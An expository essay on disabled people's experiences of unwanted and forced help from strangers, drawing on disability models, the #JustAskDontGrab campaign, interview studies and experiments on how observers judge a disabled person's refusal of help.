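# Asking before helping: disabled people on unwanted help, interdependence in assistive technology, and AI assistants that step in unasked

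## What independence and help mean to disabled people

Disabled people often receive help they did not ask for, from strangers in the street, relatives and paid carers, and more recently from devices and software that detect a difficulty and act on it. Some of this help is welcome, and some makes the task harder. Holding a door open is the usual example. *Hands Off*, a lecture to the University of Oxford (Kavanagh, 2022), describes a passer-by who sees a wheelchair user coming and holds the door open with an arm across the frame. The wheelchair user would have managed the door alone, but now the helper's body fills the gap that the wheelchair has to go through. Kavanagh, who is blind and campaigns against unwanted touch, has wheelchair-using friends who call this "the armpit-sniffing dance".

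A wheelchair user describes a worse outcome in The Mighty's *Please Ask Before Helping Someone With a Disability* (2019). The writer was going through double doors to see a doctor, holding one handle to steady the chair and propel it through while opening the other door. Someone jumped up and swung both doors open without a word. The writer had no time to let go, came out of the chair, dropped keys and phone, and was in pain afterwards. The writer concedes that opening a door from a wheelchair can look like a struggle, but says there is a process to it.

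Disability organisations respond to such cases by teaching the ask-before-helping norm. A helper offers help, waits for an answer, acts only if the person says yes, and then follows the person's directions. This is the first of ten tips in the *Disability Etiquette Guide* from United Spinal, an American organisation for people with spinal cord injuries. Kavanagh, who started the #JustAskDontGrab campaign, teaches nearly the same steps.

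The norm does not rule out unrequested help, meaning help or an offer of help that the recipient did not ask for. Most offers are unrequested, and many people are glad of them. Unwanted help is help the recipient does not want, whether or not the helper asked first. Forced help is help given without consent or after a refusal. Pushing a stranger's wheelchair unasked is forced help, and so was pulling those two doors open.

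### Models of disability

People who step in without asking usually mean well. Writers on disability trace this habit to general ideas about what disability is, which they call models. Each model includes a view of where the problem lies, and therefore of who should help whom.

Under the medical model, disability is a fault in a person's body or mind, and the remedy is treatment. On this view, help should come from a doctor, therapist or other professional, who decides what to do, and the disabled person should comply. In *Encounters of help*, an interview study with six disabled people, Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova (2025) grant that this view has been useful in allocating treatment and services. It causes problems when it spreads beyond the clinic. Kavanagh argues that a belief in fixing impairments makes non-disabled people feel entitled to handle disabled people's bodies, and that they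 then see a white cane or a wheelchair as a sign of incapacity, when it is what lets its owner get about.

The charity model also locates the fault in the disabled person's body, and it adds pity. In this model, disability is a tragedy, the helper is any generous non-disabled person, and the disabled person owes thanks. Kavanagh recalls the collecting boxes that stood on British high streets until the 1980s, shaped like a little girl with a leg brace holding out a tin. She describes the result as an unspoken contract to exchange kindness for gratitude, so anyone who turns down help seems to have broken it. Oliver, in *The Disability Movement and the Professions*, identifies tragedy and illness as the two views of disability that dominated the twentieth century.

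Ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people. Benevolent ableism is well-meant treatment based on the assumption that disabled people are less capable or need protection. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova cite a finding from social psychology that suggests why it can feel like kindness to the person doing it. People consistently rate disabled people low on competence and higher on good intentions towards others, and that combination produces a wish to protect them.

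British activists opposed both of these views with the social model. The model comes from *Fundamental Principles of Disability* (1976), which records a meeting between two campaigning groups, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation and the Disability Alliance, and includes a commentary by each. The Union, an organisation of disabled people, distinguished impairment from disability, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. Impairment is a feature of the body, such as a missing limb or an organ that does not work as it should. Disability is the disadvantage that society adds by organising itself with little or no thought for people who have impairments. The Union observed that people who wear glasses for mildly impaired sight are no poorer than their neighbours, because society does not exclude them as it excludes people who are blind or use wheelchairs. The Union defined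 impairment as physical, but later usage also includes impairments of the mind.

If society disables people, the most useful help changes their surroundings. Oliver argues that a barrier-free building serves everyone with a mobility impairment, along with parents pushing prams and porters with trolleys, while rehabilitation serves only those who can get it. For the double doors, this means a push button, which the injured wheelchair user also asks for. The social model still has a place for one person helping another, but with a condition. One principle the two groups accepted before they met was that professionals, experts and others who seek to help must be committed to promoting disabled people's control over their own lives. The ask-before-helping norm applies that principle to brief encounters on the pavement.

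The social model helps less when someone's difficulty is pain or exhaustion, which an automatic door does not remove. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova object that it overlooks the limits the body itself imposes and that, by prizing independence, it can make help seem like something to avoid. They prefer the bio-psycho-social model, in which how well a person functions depends on their body, their surroundings (including other people's readiness to help) and personal resources such as ways of coping. Critics associate some versions of this model with an emphasis on personal responsibility that serves to justify cuts in health care and welfare.

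### Independence as control

Rehabilitation professionals and disabled activists have both made independence their goal, but they mean different things by it. In *Social Policy and Disability*, Oliver (1988) wrote that professionals tend to define independence as self-care, meaning washing, dressing, using the toilet, cooking and eating without assistance, while disabled people define it as being in control of their lives and making the decisions. Yildiz and Gerling (2026) report in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI*, a review of 70 papers on accessible technology, that the philosopher of education Solveig Reindal drew the same distinction.

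In Oliver's later essay, rehabilitation staff urge disabled people to dress themselves, while disabled people care more about deciding who will dress them, when, and in which clothes. He adds that governments take independence to mean self-reliance and not being a burden on the state. By the professionals' standard, a person who takes half the morning to dress alone is independent, however little time that leaves for anything else. The sociologist Irving Zola, who had a mobility impairment, experienced this pressure himself. In *The Independent Living Movement*, Zola (1988) recalls that people who had struggled through fear and pain to climb a flight of stairs were then told that they must always climb them, to keep up their strength and independence.

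The independent living movement, named in Zola's title, defined independence as control. Willig Levy (1988), in *A People's History of the Independent Living Movement*, reports that many people date the movement's start to 1962, when Ed Roberts enrolled at the University of California, Berkeley. Roberts had caught polio at 14 and relied on an iron lung, a machine that encloses the body and does the work of breathing. No student residence could take the machine, so he lived in the campus hospital and treated it as a dormitory. With money from a state programme, he and another student, John Hessler, hired, trained and fired their own attendants. Willig Levy calls this being "independently dependent". Other people did much of the physical work, but the two students decided who those people were. In 1972 Roberts and his associates founded a Center for Independent Living for the wider community.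 The Berkeley group held that disabled people were consumers of services, not patients. An attendant who works under the disabled person's direction is called a personal assistant.

The independent living movement's own texts agree that independence does not mean doing everything alone. In Disabled in Action's *A conversation with Judy Heumann on Independent Living*, Heumann, who co-founded the campaign group, says the concept was never about doing things alone. She defines it as directing other people to do what she would do herself if she had no disability. Ratzka (2003), in *What is Independent Living*, denies that it means wanting to do everything by oneself or needing nobody, and asks for the same choices and control that non-disabled neighbours take for granted. In 2017, the United Nations committee on disability rights also warned, in a definition that Ratzka's page reproduces, against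 interpreting independent living solely as the ability to carry out daily activities by oneself.

*Moving Up & Out*, a collection of first-person accounts from the American disability rights organisation DREDF, includes the account of a woman named Paula, who had had polio. She needed three hours to get dressed and out of bed without help, but with a paid attendant she could be in her van and on the way to work in 45 minutes. She called herself as independent as any non-disabled person because she could choose where she worked and who her friends were.

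Oliver draws a sharper contrast than the evidence justifies. He wrote as an advocate, and the texts that support him come mostly from the movement's leaders. Other disabled people value doing things unaided. In the same collection as Paula, a woman named Tarri remembers her first power wheelchair and how wonderful it was to do something under her own power. The Union's aims included the greatest possible independence in daily activities as well as full control. Roberts had been told for years that he could not operate a motorised wheelchair. Then he fell in love, found it inconvenient to have someone pushing him, and learned to drive one in a day and a half. Independence as control covers these cases too, since a person in charge of her own support may decide to do without it. The two meanings conflict when somebody else decides for her, whether by insisting on help or by insisting that she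 manage alone.

### Assistive technology and access needs

Assistive technology means the devices and software that help disabled people do things, from white canes to screen readers, which read on-screen text aloud. Yildiz and Gerling report that much early research in the field aimed to reduce users' reliance on human carers, making the professional idea of independence an engineering goal. More recent work gives weight to users' freedom to choose how and when to use assistance.

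Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova interviewed a woman with mostly invisible impairments who likes to order through an app on her phone in bars and restaurants. Someone else still brings the drink to her table, but she doesn't have to explain why she can't carry it. The app changes who starts the exchange and how much she has to explain about herself, which is a real gain by the control definition. Oliver remarked in 1988 that nobody in a modern industrial society is completely independent, and that disabled people's dependence differs from everyone else's only in degree. Thirty years later, Bennett, Brady and Branham based a proposal for assistive technology research on the related idea of interdependence.

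The woman in the bar would otherwise have had to explain her access need, which is what a person requires in order to take part, stated as a function rather than a diagnosis. "Read it word for word" is an access need. A helper who hears only the name of an eye disease still does not know whether to read, describe or keep quiet. Telling a person or a system about an impairment or an access need is called disclosure. Strangers often ask about the impairment when they should ask about the access need. Kavanagh describes people who want to know how much she can see before they will help her. United Spinal advises that most people would rather not discuss their bodies or medical history with someone they have just met. A helper can learn what is useful by asking what the person would like done, without asking about their medical history.

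### Why the same act can be a courtesy or an intrusion

Some disabled people welcome having a door held. A reader with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) wrote to the Santa Barbara Independent to disagree with an article whose writer was sometimes annoyed when too many people tried to help. The reader faces so many physical barriers that an offer to hold a door makes the day nicer. The wheelchair user at the double doors, by contrast, was using the handle for support and has conditions in which an unexpected movement can cause extreme pain. Much of the difference comes from what each person's body needs and what each was doing at the time.

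Whether help is welcome also varies within one person. A wheelchair user told Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova that he wanted the help people offered about 70% of the time, yet he wished more of them would approach him, because asking every day left him feeling like an inconvenience. How often people receive offers probably matters too. Four of the six people in the study rarely received any, and the researchers think it plausible that people who receive them constantly would be less pleased, but the sample was too small to test this.

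Help can also cause a problem later. The woman who orders by phone was on a train when some men, while still telling her they would help, tried to take her bag and put it somewhere high. She would not have been able to get it down again, and the men might have left the train before she did. A passenger who can reach the rack would not have that problem and would call the men's behavior good manners.

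The practical reason to ask is that a stranger can see almost none of this: the pain, the grip on the handle, the station where she gets off, the number of people who have already offered that day. That reason holds even for people who find the question tiresome. In *When you're in a wheelchair*, a newspaper column, Moore says he is learning to get used to offers when he quite obviously doesn't need help. He calls asking good practice because disabled people differ so much from one another, and because the same person needs help at some times and not at others. When he doesn't need the help, he only has to give a short reply, though the person he turns down sometimes sulks. But it frightens him when people put their hands on his chair without warning.

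## How unrequested help from strangers goes wrong

Strangers who step in unasked usually go through the same steps, often within a second or two. They notice a sign, such as a white cane, a wheelchair or hesitation at a kerb. They guess from it that the person cannot manage, guess what she wants done, and then act. They can go wrong at any step, and because nobody has spoken, the disabled person often has no chance to correct them until a hand is already on her arm.

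### The start of #JustAskDontGrab

Kavanagh was born with ocular albinism, which impairs her sight, but for most of her life she rejected the idea that she was blind or disabled. In 2017 and 2018 she learned to use a white cane. Strangers then began dragging her across roads, pushing her into seats and shoving her onto trains she didn't want to catch. She had always had the impairment, so her account is a rough comparison of how strangers treated her before and after the cane made it visible, though it covers only one person and relies on memory.

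Enable Magazine's *Just Ask, Don't Grab* recounts that Kavanagh began tweeting about these incidents in 2018 and found that many other disabled people had similar stories. The hashtag gave them a place to post and was also a short instruction to everyone else. People use it to describe good encounters as well as bad ones. Kavanagh told the magazine that she welcomes polite offers, even though she doesn't always need help.

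One day before the pandemic, she decided to count. She experienced unwanted touch 16 times in an hour, while taking a bus to a shop and another back home. Susan, a cane user in New Zealand, made a similar count on 19 March 2020, just as people were being told to keep their distance from each other. *#AccessDeniedDiaries by Susan* describes a trip by bus to the doctor and the shops, with about five blocks of walking. Five different strangers pushed, pulled or patted her, and she usually didn't know they were there until they touched her. She says it wasn't even a bad day. Each count covers one person on one day, so neither gives a rate for anyone else, but both women describe such contact as routine.

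### From a sign to a guess about ability

Susan's trip also shows how a stranger can misread what a disabled person is doing. As she was getting off a bus, someone asked four times whether she needed help, and each time she firmly said no. When she then felt for the ground with her foot, the person shrieked at her, presumably thinking she was starting to fall. Using a foot this way is a sensible way to find the ground without seeing it.

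Social psychologists have a theory about why strangers making such guesses tend to assume incapacity. Susan Fiske and colleagues set out the stereotype content model in *A model of (often mixed) stereotype content* (2002). They proposed that people judge social groups by warmth, or how friendly and trustworthy a group's intentions seem, and by competence, or how able its members seem to carry those intentions out. People tend to see high-status groups as competent, and groups that compete with their own as cold. Each combination goes with a different emotion: admiration for groups that seem warm and competent, envy for the competent but cold, contempt for those that seem neither, and pity for the warm but incompetent.

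W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model*, a textbook extract, places disabled people in the pity group alongside older adults, based on answers from a representative sample of American adults. Wu and Fiske (2019), in *Disability's Incompetent-but-Warm Stereotype Guides Selective Empathy*, report the same pattern in surveys from 15 countries, including Uganda and Norway. They add that people extend the limits of a physical impairment to the person's mind and treat disabled adults as not fully grown up. *Back into Life—With a Power Wheelchair*, a German study of people who had had severe strokes, includes an example from a participant named Lukas. On several occasions, restaurant staff offered a menu to everyone at the table except him, and he concluded that people assume a wheelchair user is stupid.

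In the model, the stereotype leads to an emotion and the emotion leads to behaviour. Wu and Fiske distinguish pity from empathy because pity requires the other person to stay in a lower position. Unneeded help can satisfy pity because it presents the helper as capable and the recipient as incapable. Psychologists call this overhelping, and it is sometimes deliberate. The warmth half of the stereotype may matter too, although Wu and Fiske do not make this point, because a stranger who expects a disabled person to be sweet-natured has little reason to expect them to refuse help.

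The model explains why strangers so often underestimate what disabled people can do, but it explains less about how those strangers behave. The surveys record how people rate groups, which may differ from how they act towards a disabled person they meet. The model also covers opposite kinds of behaviour. Wu and Fiske say that people respond to disabled people with both active help and passive neglect, and they cite experiments in which people sat further away from a disabled person and tried to end the conversation sooner. The theory therefore fits both the passer-by who grabs a cane user and the one who looks away, and it doesn't predict which of them a cane user will meet.

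### Why people take a mobility aid for a sign of incapacity

People take a cane or a wheelchair as proof that its owner has an unsolved problem, even though the device is there because it solves that problem. This is partly because the impairment is easier to see than the skill. An onlooker can tell from a white cane that its owner sees little or nothing, but can't see what the owner learns through it about the kerb or the wall ahead.

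For *In the Shadow of Misperception*, Shinohara and Wobbrock interviewed 20 people about using assistive technology around others. They found that some devices marked their users as disabled, and that other people commonly believed users would be helpless without their devices. Strangers shout at Kavanagh in the street to ask if she is lost. She believes they do this because they can't imagine a blind person being out alone and knowing the way.

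Badly designed places also contribute to unwanted help. Susan writes that whenever such a place makes her visibly struggle, onlookers take it as further proof that disabled people always need saving. Soetemans and Jackson, in *The Influence of Accessibility on Perceptions of People with Disabilities*, cite a similar theory that pity and unwanted help arise where social conditions fail to show what people can do. On this account, a flight of steps prompts strangers to help both because it creates a real difficulty and because it makes the person facing it look less able in general.

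A cane or stick does give strangers some true information. A woman with mostly non-visible impairments told Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova that when she had a stick with her, another woman helped automatically. A severely sight-impaired man in the same study said his cane defines him in other people's eyes, which he finds a big mental barrier, but that it also helps them understand his needs. A cane shows that a person has trouble seeing, but strangers go wrong when they also take it to mean that she is lost or wants to cross the road.

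### Guessing what the person wants

A stranger can notice a real barrier and still offer the wrong help. In the German stroke study, a waitress offered to help a customer use a café toilet that a wheelchair could not reach. The customer could walk two or three steps and would have managed with her brother's help, but she would not do it with a complete stranger and felt the offer crossed a line. Because the waitress had asked first, the customer could turn her down. Participants in the same study welcomed a shop assistant who came out of a small shop with steps at the door and asked what they needed, leaving them to choose the help.

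Strangers who don't ask before helping may act on a wrong guess about what the person needs. A wheelchair user who posted under the campaign's hashtag was at a self-service checkout when a member of staff lifted the shopping basket from her lap and tugged it out of her hands. She had given no sign of wanting help, and what the employee meant to do would have made the checkout harder to use. Kavanagh describes drivers who tell her she can cross in front of them because they assume she is waiting for permission, when she is listening to a motorbike coming round the corner.

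The sight-impaired man in Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova's study said that an acquaintance, also severely sight-impaired, had been grabbed and taken across roads they did not want to cross. The story is second-hand, but it matches Kavanagh's own accounts of people pulling her onto the wrong train. In each case the helper saw a blind person near a road or a train and assumed where that person wanted to go. Wu and Fiske observe that people who help someone from their own group usually have some understanding of that person's concerns, but people who help a pitied group tend to lack it.

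### The act and the harm

Some disabled people do need and want help, but are hurt by the way a stranger gives it. A woman named Vicky posted that she almost fell when a man grabbed her crutches to help as she was getting off a bus. When people grab Susan's white cane, she can't sense what is around her while they move her. A first-person account from the British organisation Equal Lives describes people hauling the writer across roads without any warning about steps, which the writer compares to being a piece of abandoned luggage.

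Other harms depend on impairments that a stranger can't see. One woman with a nerve disorder reported that the lightest touch can feel like a blow from a sledgehammer. Her account is in The Independent's *Disabled women are being constantly groped without their consent*, by the criminologist Hannah Mason-Bish. Kavanagh adds that an unexpected touch can overload the senses of some autistic people and put people with weak immune systems at risk of infection.

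Once a stranger has started helping, saying no may not stop them. A wheelchair user named Gregory posted that a stranger announced he would take over and started to push. Gregory thanked him and said he could manage, but the stranger insisted and kept pushing. When Gregory asked him to take his hands off the chair, the stranger called him rude. By then the help was forced. Kavanagh has found "no" and "stop" so useless that she now squawks like a bird, because people are more likely to let go of her when they hear a loud, strange noise than when she asks them to.

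The steps Kavanagh teaches follow the ask-before-helping norm, with an introduction before the offer and a goodbye at the end. Because the helper offers and gets an answer, they don't have to guess what the disabled person can do or what she wants. The introduction and the goodbye seem to come from Kavanagh's experience as a blind person. Someone who can't see who is speaking needs to hear that a person is there and talking to her, and later that the person has gone.

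### When help and assault begin the same way

In *As A Disabled Woman, I'm Harassed On The Street Daily*, Kavanagh writes that she was waiting at a pedestrian crossing when a man announced that he would look after her. He pulled her into the road and would not let go when they reached the other side. He stroked her arm and touched her breasts while telling her he wanted to take care of her. When she got free, he followed her, asking where she lived and which train she was catching. She reached a station she knew, where staff looked after her and saw her onto her train.

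Until they reached the far kerb, this man had acted like the well-meaning strangers who grab blind people. He had approached a blind woman, said something kind and taken her across the road without waiting for an answer. Kavanagh writes that silent touching terrifies her because she never knows whether it is a helping hand or another sexual assault. A blind woman can't see the stranger's face or hands, so she has less to go on than a sighted woman when she has to decide at once whether to fight. Wheelchair users can face the same uncertainty. One woman told Mason-Bish's project that when a stranger forcibly pushed her across a road in her chair, she feared he was kidnapping her.

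The fear has a statistical basis. In her Oxford lecture, Kavanagh cited figures for the three years to March 2018, in which 5.7% of disabled women had experienced a sexual assault in the previous year, compared with 3% of non-disabled women and 1.1% of disabled men. Given these rates, a disabled woman can't reasonably assume that an offer of help is never a pretext for assault, though the figures don't measure how often it is, because they cover all sexual assaults, including those by partners and acquaintances.

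Other people may not recognise the assault even when they see it. A blind woman writing in Varsity, a student newspaper, says that when a man puts his hands on her breasts to help her across a street, many people will not recognise it as sexual harassment. She thinks they find it hard to believe that anyone would desire a blind woman. Kavanagh met similar disbelief from the British Transport Police in 2018, after a man who kept saying he wanted to guide her grabbed her and touched her breasts in a tunnel at King's Cross station. The police told her that, being blind, she must have been confused, and they did not check the tunnel's cameras.

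Kavanagh does want bystanders to step in when they see this kind of thing, which is itself a form of unrequested help. She recommends creating a distraction, such as dropping some coins or asking the woman the time, so that the woman knows someone has noticed and has a chance to move away. When a person in a supermarket kept following Kavanagh and petting her guide dog, another shopper fetched a member of staff, who got the person to leave her alone. Neither the shopper nor the employee needed to touch her. Kavanagh also tells bystanders not to call the police or post a video unless the person being harassed agrees, so that person decides what happens next.

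### Private Places, Public Spaces

Mason-Bish, who works at the University of Sussex, contacted Kavanagh after reading her tweets. Mason-Bish had looked for research on disabled women's experiences of harassment in public and found none. Together they set up a project, Private Places, Public Spaces, to collect accounts of non-consensual touching. Disability Talk's *How Disabled Women and Non-Binary People Experience Non-Consensual Touching* (2019) included their call for stories from disabled women and non-binary people whom strangers had touched in public without consent. Contributors sent their stories through a website, and with their permission the researchers published anonymised versions on a blog. More than 20 stories arrived in the first week, and there were over 70 by the time of Kavanagh's lecture. *Disability, Gender, Bodies and Boundaries* (Mason-Bish, 2025) draws on research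 with more than 70 people.

The accounts range from clumsy help to punching and sexual assault. Mason-Bish reports that the most common theme is daily touching without consent. Some contributors said they now live a "smaller life" and avoid going out, and others go out only with a partner or carer. Several said that when they objected, helpers turned hostile. Kavanagh quotes one contributor who felt like public property and thought that people, though sometimes well-intentioned, were acting on their own idea of what having a disability means.

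The project is good evidence of what happens in these encounters and how they feel, but it can't show how common they are. It invited contributions from people who had experienced unwanted touching, which left out disabled women who hadn't, and those who had suffered most probably had the strongest reason to write. Most contributors say that it happens every day, but other disabled women may experience it less often. The project also left out men. Kavanagh and Mason-Bish acknowledge that disabled men experience unwanted touching too, and explain that they chose women and non-binary people because of the particular threat of sexual harassment.

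There seems to be no representative survey of how often strangers help disabled people unasked, or how much of that help is unwanted. The nearest large surveys cover other topics. *Attitudes research*, by the British disability charity Scope, includes a 2022 survey of 4,015 disabled adults. It gives a figure of 33% for people making assumptions about or judging a disabled person's capability, but none for the help that may follow. ComRes (2017) polled 1,609 disabled adults of working age and weighted the results to represent the country. In that poll, 30% reported hostile behaviour motivated by their disability, which would not obviously include pushing someone's wheelchair out of kindness. The British government ran its own disability survey in 2021, but Disability Unit's *Respondent characteristics* states that it was not designed to be representative, since anyone who wished could answer.

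### Too little help, and disbelief

Interviews that do not start from bad experiences give a more mixed picture. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova asked their six participants about help in general and heard about unneeded help, wrong help and no help at all. The woman whose bag the men on the train put out of reach also said she doesn't go into a busy coffee shop if there is no free table near the counter, because she can't carry her order and doubts that anyone will offer to help. Another woman, who has non-visible impairments, said that people sometimes ignore her when she asks for information, so she tries twice and then asks someone else. A wheelchair user thought that some strangers hold back because they fear giving offence or being blamed if something goes wrong.

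The severely sight-impaired man rarely received offers of help from strangers, whereas Kavanagh was touched 16 times in an hour. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova suggest that the public understands some impairments better than others and that blindness still frightens people. That can't fully explain the difference, because Kavanagh is blind too. All three visibly disabled people in the study were men, and the three women had mainly non-visible impairments, so the study could not show whether strangers touch women more readily. The researchers recommend that future studies use diaries to record small incidents that people might forget or dismiss by the time of an interview.

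Strangers can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a disabled person has no impairment. *Walking on eggshells* (2025) examines this in accessible parking bays in England, which are for drivers and passengers with a permit called a Blue Badge. The researcher, who also uses these bays, interviewed 20 badge holders, chosen from more than 300 survey respondents to cover a wide range of people and encounters. Strangers had asked interviewees what was wrong with them, told them they didn't look disabled, or stared at them. Like the Sussex project, the study describes these encounters but does not estimate how many badge holders have them.

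Strangers challenge people with visible impairments as well as those with non-visible ones. Of the 20 people interviewed, 11 described their impairment as always visible, six as sometimes visible and three as never visible. Amir, who uses a wheelchair, travels in an ordinary car seat with the chair folded in the boot. Passers-by see a young man sitting in a car and tell him, often with swearing, that the space is for real disabled people. Several other wheelchair users had also faced questions or looks, usually before they got the chair out. A visible aid doesn't always prevent this. A man stood and stared at Anna while she was holding her crutches up above the level of the car door. In *The impact of UK social distancing guidance*, a separate study of the pandemic, a badge holder in her fifties said people had called her too young to have a stick.

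These challenges and the unwanted help depend on the same narrow picture of a disabled person, which leads strangers to assume that anyone who fits it is helpless and anyone who doesn't is pretending. The parking study connects the suspicion to years of British politicians and newspapers describing benefit claimants as fakers and scroungers. That is plausible, but 20 interviews with badge holders can't establish what the strangers were thinking. Wu and Fiske write that sympathy for disabled people rests on the assumption that they are not to blame for their situation, and in preliminary data people felt less empathy for those they held responsible for their own impairments. That research did not deal with suspected fraud, but people would presumably also lose sympathy for someone who seems to be cheating for a parking space.

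Some people in the parking study manage how visible their disability is to strangers. When Katie, who is under 30, is alone, she uses her walking stick to get from the front of the car to the back so that people won't judge her. She wouldn't do this with a companion, and she thinks her limp is probably more pronounced when she is alone. Emma, who is in her fifties, needs her stick because one knee gives way. She knows it makes strangers more likely to believe her when she parks in an accessible bay or takes a seat, but it also makes her look vulnerable, and she worries about who might notice.

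## Accepting, refusing and asking for help

When a stranger asks before helping, the disabled person has to answer. She may want the help and have to explain how to give it, or want to refuse without causing a scene. If nobody offers, she has to decide whether to ask. All of this takes effort, and if she refuses, she may lose the other person's goodwill.

### Asking for help and directing it

Dawn Braithwaite and Nancy Eckstein interviewed 30 disabled people for *Reconceptualizing Supportive Interactions* (2003), a study of how people get the practical help they need and avoid help they don't want. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova report that the interviewees preferred to ask for help themselves, or to accept an offer when they clearly needed it. They objected when helpers treated them like children or drew attention by making a big deal of helping, and they felt unsafe when helpers ignored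 their directions. The wheelchair user at the double doors could have told a helper to leave one handle alone if the helper had waited for directions.

Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova's own six interviewees generally preferred being offered help to having to ask. Offers made things quicker and made their struggles less obvious to other people. One wheelchair user said that asking a lot of people for help with very simple things can be "quite humiliating" and saps his motivation. The two studies may not conflict, since most of these interviewees rarely got offers, and people may prefer offers until they get more than they want.

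Asking takes some planning. One woman in the study catches a stranger's eye, smiles, and asks only if the stranger smiles back. Another picks someone who looks like a grandmother, because she hopes that is safer. The wheelchair user asks staff, because helping customers is part of their job. He also asks people who are alone, so that he disturbs only one person and keeps the matter private. Several of these methods depend on seeing people's faces, so blind people probably have more reason to want others to speak first.

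Asking for help can also be a pleasure for both people. Haddayr Copley-Woods, who has multiple sclerosis and sometimes uses crutches or a wheelchair, describes this in *The Problems With Help You Didn't Ask For*, a radio interview on To the Best of Our Knowledge. When she asks a passing shopper to get aspirin down from a high shelf, she feels good that someone cared enough to do it, and she thinks the shopper enjoys the connection too. But she dislikes it when people run over to press a lift button for her, because she can press it herself from her wheelchair.

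She sometimes accepts help she doesn't need. When an elderly person wants to open the door, she is often "extremely gracious", because other people usually treat that person as helpless and this is a chance to help someone else. Whether she does this depends on the person and the day. Accepting help can therefore be a favour to the helper, who may leave believing that the help was necessary.

### The expectation of gratitude

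Kavanagh describes an exchange of kindness for gratitude, which becomes obvious when she refuses help and the would-be helper says "I was only trying to help" or tells her she should be grateful. She thinks the refusal threatens the helper's view of themselves as a good person. The helper's hurt feelings then take priority over any pain or fear the disabled person has just felt.

Psychologists connect this expectation with benevolent ableism, which Michelle Nario-Redmond, Alexia Kemerling and Arielle Silverman examined in *Hostile, Benevolent, and Ambivalent Ableism* (2019). According to *Disability Prejudice* (2020), a policy brief from the Society for the Psychological Study of Social Issues, paternalism has rewarded disabled people with services and care for being docile and grateful, and has then justified controlling them in the name of protection. The brief gives no data for this, but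 interviews with disabled people show something similar on a small scale.

In *Encounters with Strangers*, the disability researcher Donna Reeve describes a man she calls Robert, who uses a wheelchair outside his home and can't get through most shop doors alone. When he asks people to hold a door, some walk past or go straight in themselves. He apologises to the people he asks, then wonders at home why he said sorry, and may still be upset after lying down for an hour. When Reeve asked in a second interview whether he had to present himself in a particular way to get help, he agreed and described the "false smile" and the thanks he puts on.

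Reeve calls this emotional labour, a sociologist's term for managing one's own and other people's feelings to keep relations smooth. The term is more familiar from service jobs, where staff have to be pleasant to rude customers. Robert acts grateful while he is angry at having to ask, and Reeve cites research linking that kind of mismatch to emotional exhaustion. He knows he is acting, and she does not conclude that he believes he owes strangers gratitude. When he can't enter a shop alone, his only other choice is to stay at home. But she warns that a performance repeated often enough may become unconscious. At a supermarket with automatic doors, Robert doesn't have to ask anybody, and he says he feels good inside.

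Copley-Woods also does this work when she turns down help or puts up with it. She usually grits her teeth and tries to be pleasant. She resents unwanted help and then feels guilty about resenting it, so the encounter can bother her after the stranger has left.

None of these people objects to saying thank you. The sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who needs help every day, writes that helpers are entitled to thanks but shouldn't expect endless gratitude for passing him a box of anchovies. He also asks them not to use helping to feel better about themselves. Thanks of this kind are ordinary manners, which anyone would owe. Robert's performance is different because he has to give it in advance, to people who may still walk past.

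### How observers judge a refusal

Disabled people have some reason to worry about seeming rude. Katie Wang, Arielle Silverman, Jason Gwinn and John Dovidio tested observers' reactions in two experiments on patronising help, published in 2015 as *Independent or Ungrateful?* Patronising help looks kind but presumes that the recipient is incompetent.

Wang's *Disability Stereotypes and Biases* describes the first experiment. Its 268 participants lived in the United States. The researchers recruited 166 sighted people through an online work platform and 102 blind people through the email lists of blindness organisations. Everyone read about Mary, a blind 22-year-old who travels independently with a white cane and stops at a street corner to ask a pedestrian for directions. In one version, the pedestrian grabs her arm without her consent and insists on taking her to her destination. In the other,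 the pedestrian ignores the question and tells her to go home. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how appropriate, helpful, condescending and overbearing the pedestrian's behaviour was.

Sighted people thought the grab was much more acceptable than the hostile reply. Blind people thought both were highly inappropriate, according to *Consequences for disabled people who confront patronizing help* (Stueven, 2021), which reports on a talk Wang gave at Harvard. The difference between the groups was clear and of medium size by the usual convention (F(1, 264) = 26.64, p < .001, partial η² = .09). The two groups came from different places, and members of blindness organisations may have stronger views on the subject than other blind people. Still, the result fits Kavanagh's and Susan's reports that the strangers who grab them often seem sincerely surprised when they object.

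The second experiment added Mary's response. The researchers randomly assigned 249 people, again recruited online, to one of four versions of the story. The pedestrian either grabbed Mary or told her to go home, and Mary either went along with it or answered back. Her answer was firm but not harsh. She said "I can handle myself just fine" and explained that she only wanted simple directions. Participants then rated how warm, good-natured, rude and arrogant she was, and how much they liked her.

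Answering back lowered Mary's warmth ratings much more when the pedestrian had grabbed her than when the pedestrian had been hostile (F(1, 245) = 19.89, p < .001, partial η² = .08). When she answered back, participants who had read about the grab rated her 1.5 points less warm on a 7-point scale than those who had read about the hostile reply. They also rated the pedestrian's behaviour almost two points more appropriate. In the researchers' statistical model, this difference in appropriateness accounts for a little over 40% of the difference in warmth. The result is consistent with the idea that people dislike Mary for objecting because they see little to object to. It doesn't prove this explanation, because the researchers measured participants' views of the pedestrian but did not vary those views separately from the story.

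A follow-up, *Consequences of Confronting Patronizing Help for People with Disabilities* (2019), tested whether the penalty depends on who refuses. In its first study, 137 people read about a blind woman or a blind man who confronted patronising help. They rated the person as ruder and less warm after the confrontation than before, and the person's gender made no difference. The second study, with 368 participants, compared blind people with wheelchair users. In its scenario, a pedestrian grabbed a disabled person waiting to cross a street and tried to steer them over, and the disabled person said they did not need help. Participants rated both groups as less warm afterwards, but the drop was larger for blind people. They also found the grab more appropriate when the person was blind. According to Stueven, Wang guesses that people see blind people as more dependent, but says the cause is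 unknown.

Kavanagh read out a blind person's post about a similar incident on a real street. The blind person felt a tug on their rucksack from behind and shouted at whoever was holding it to let go. The grabber responded with a torrent of abuse, and a passer-by joined in on the grabber's side.

These experiments all involve forced help, so they don't show how people judge "no, thank you" in reply to a polite offer. Thompson and Strickland-Hughes (2024), in *Help That Hurts*, tested something closer to that case and found the opposite. They had 205 adults aged 18 to 35 and 216 aged 55 and over read about an older woman receiving help she didn't need. She had a cane in some versions, and she either objected politely or accepted reluctantly. After she objected, participants rated her as warmer and more competent and thought she needed less help. The effects were stronger among the older participants.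 Among the younger ones, objecting raised her warmth ratings only if she had a cane.

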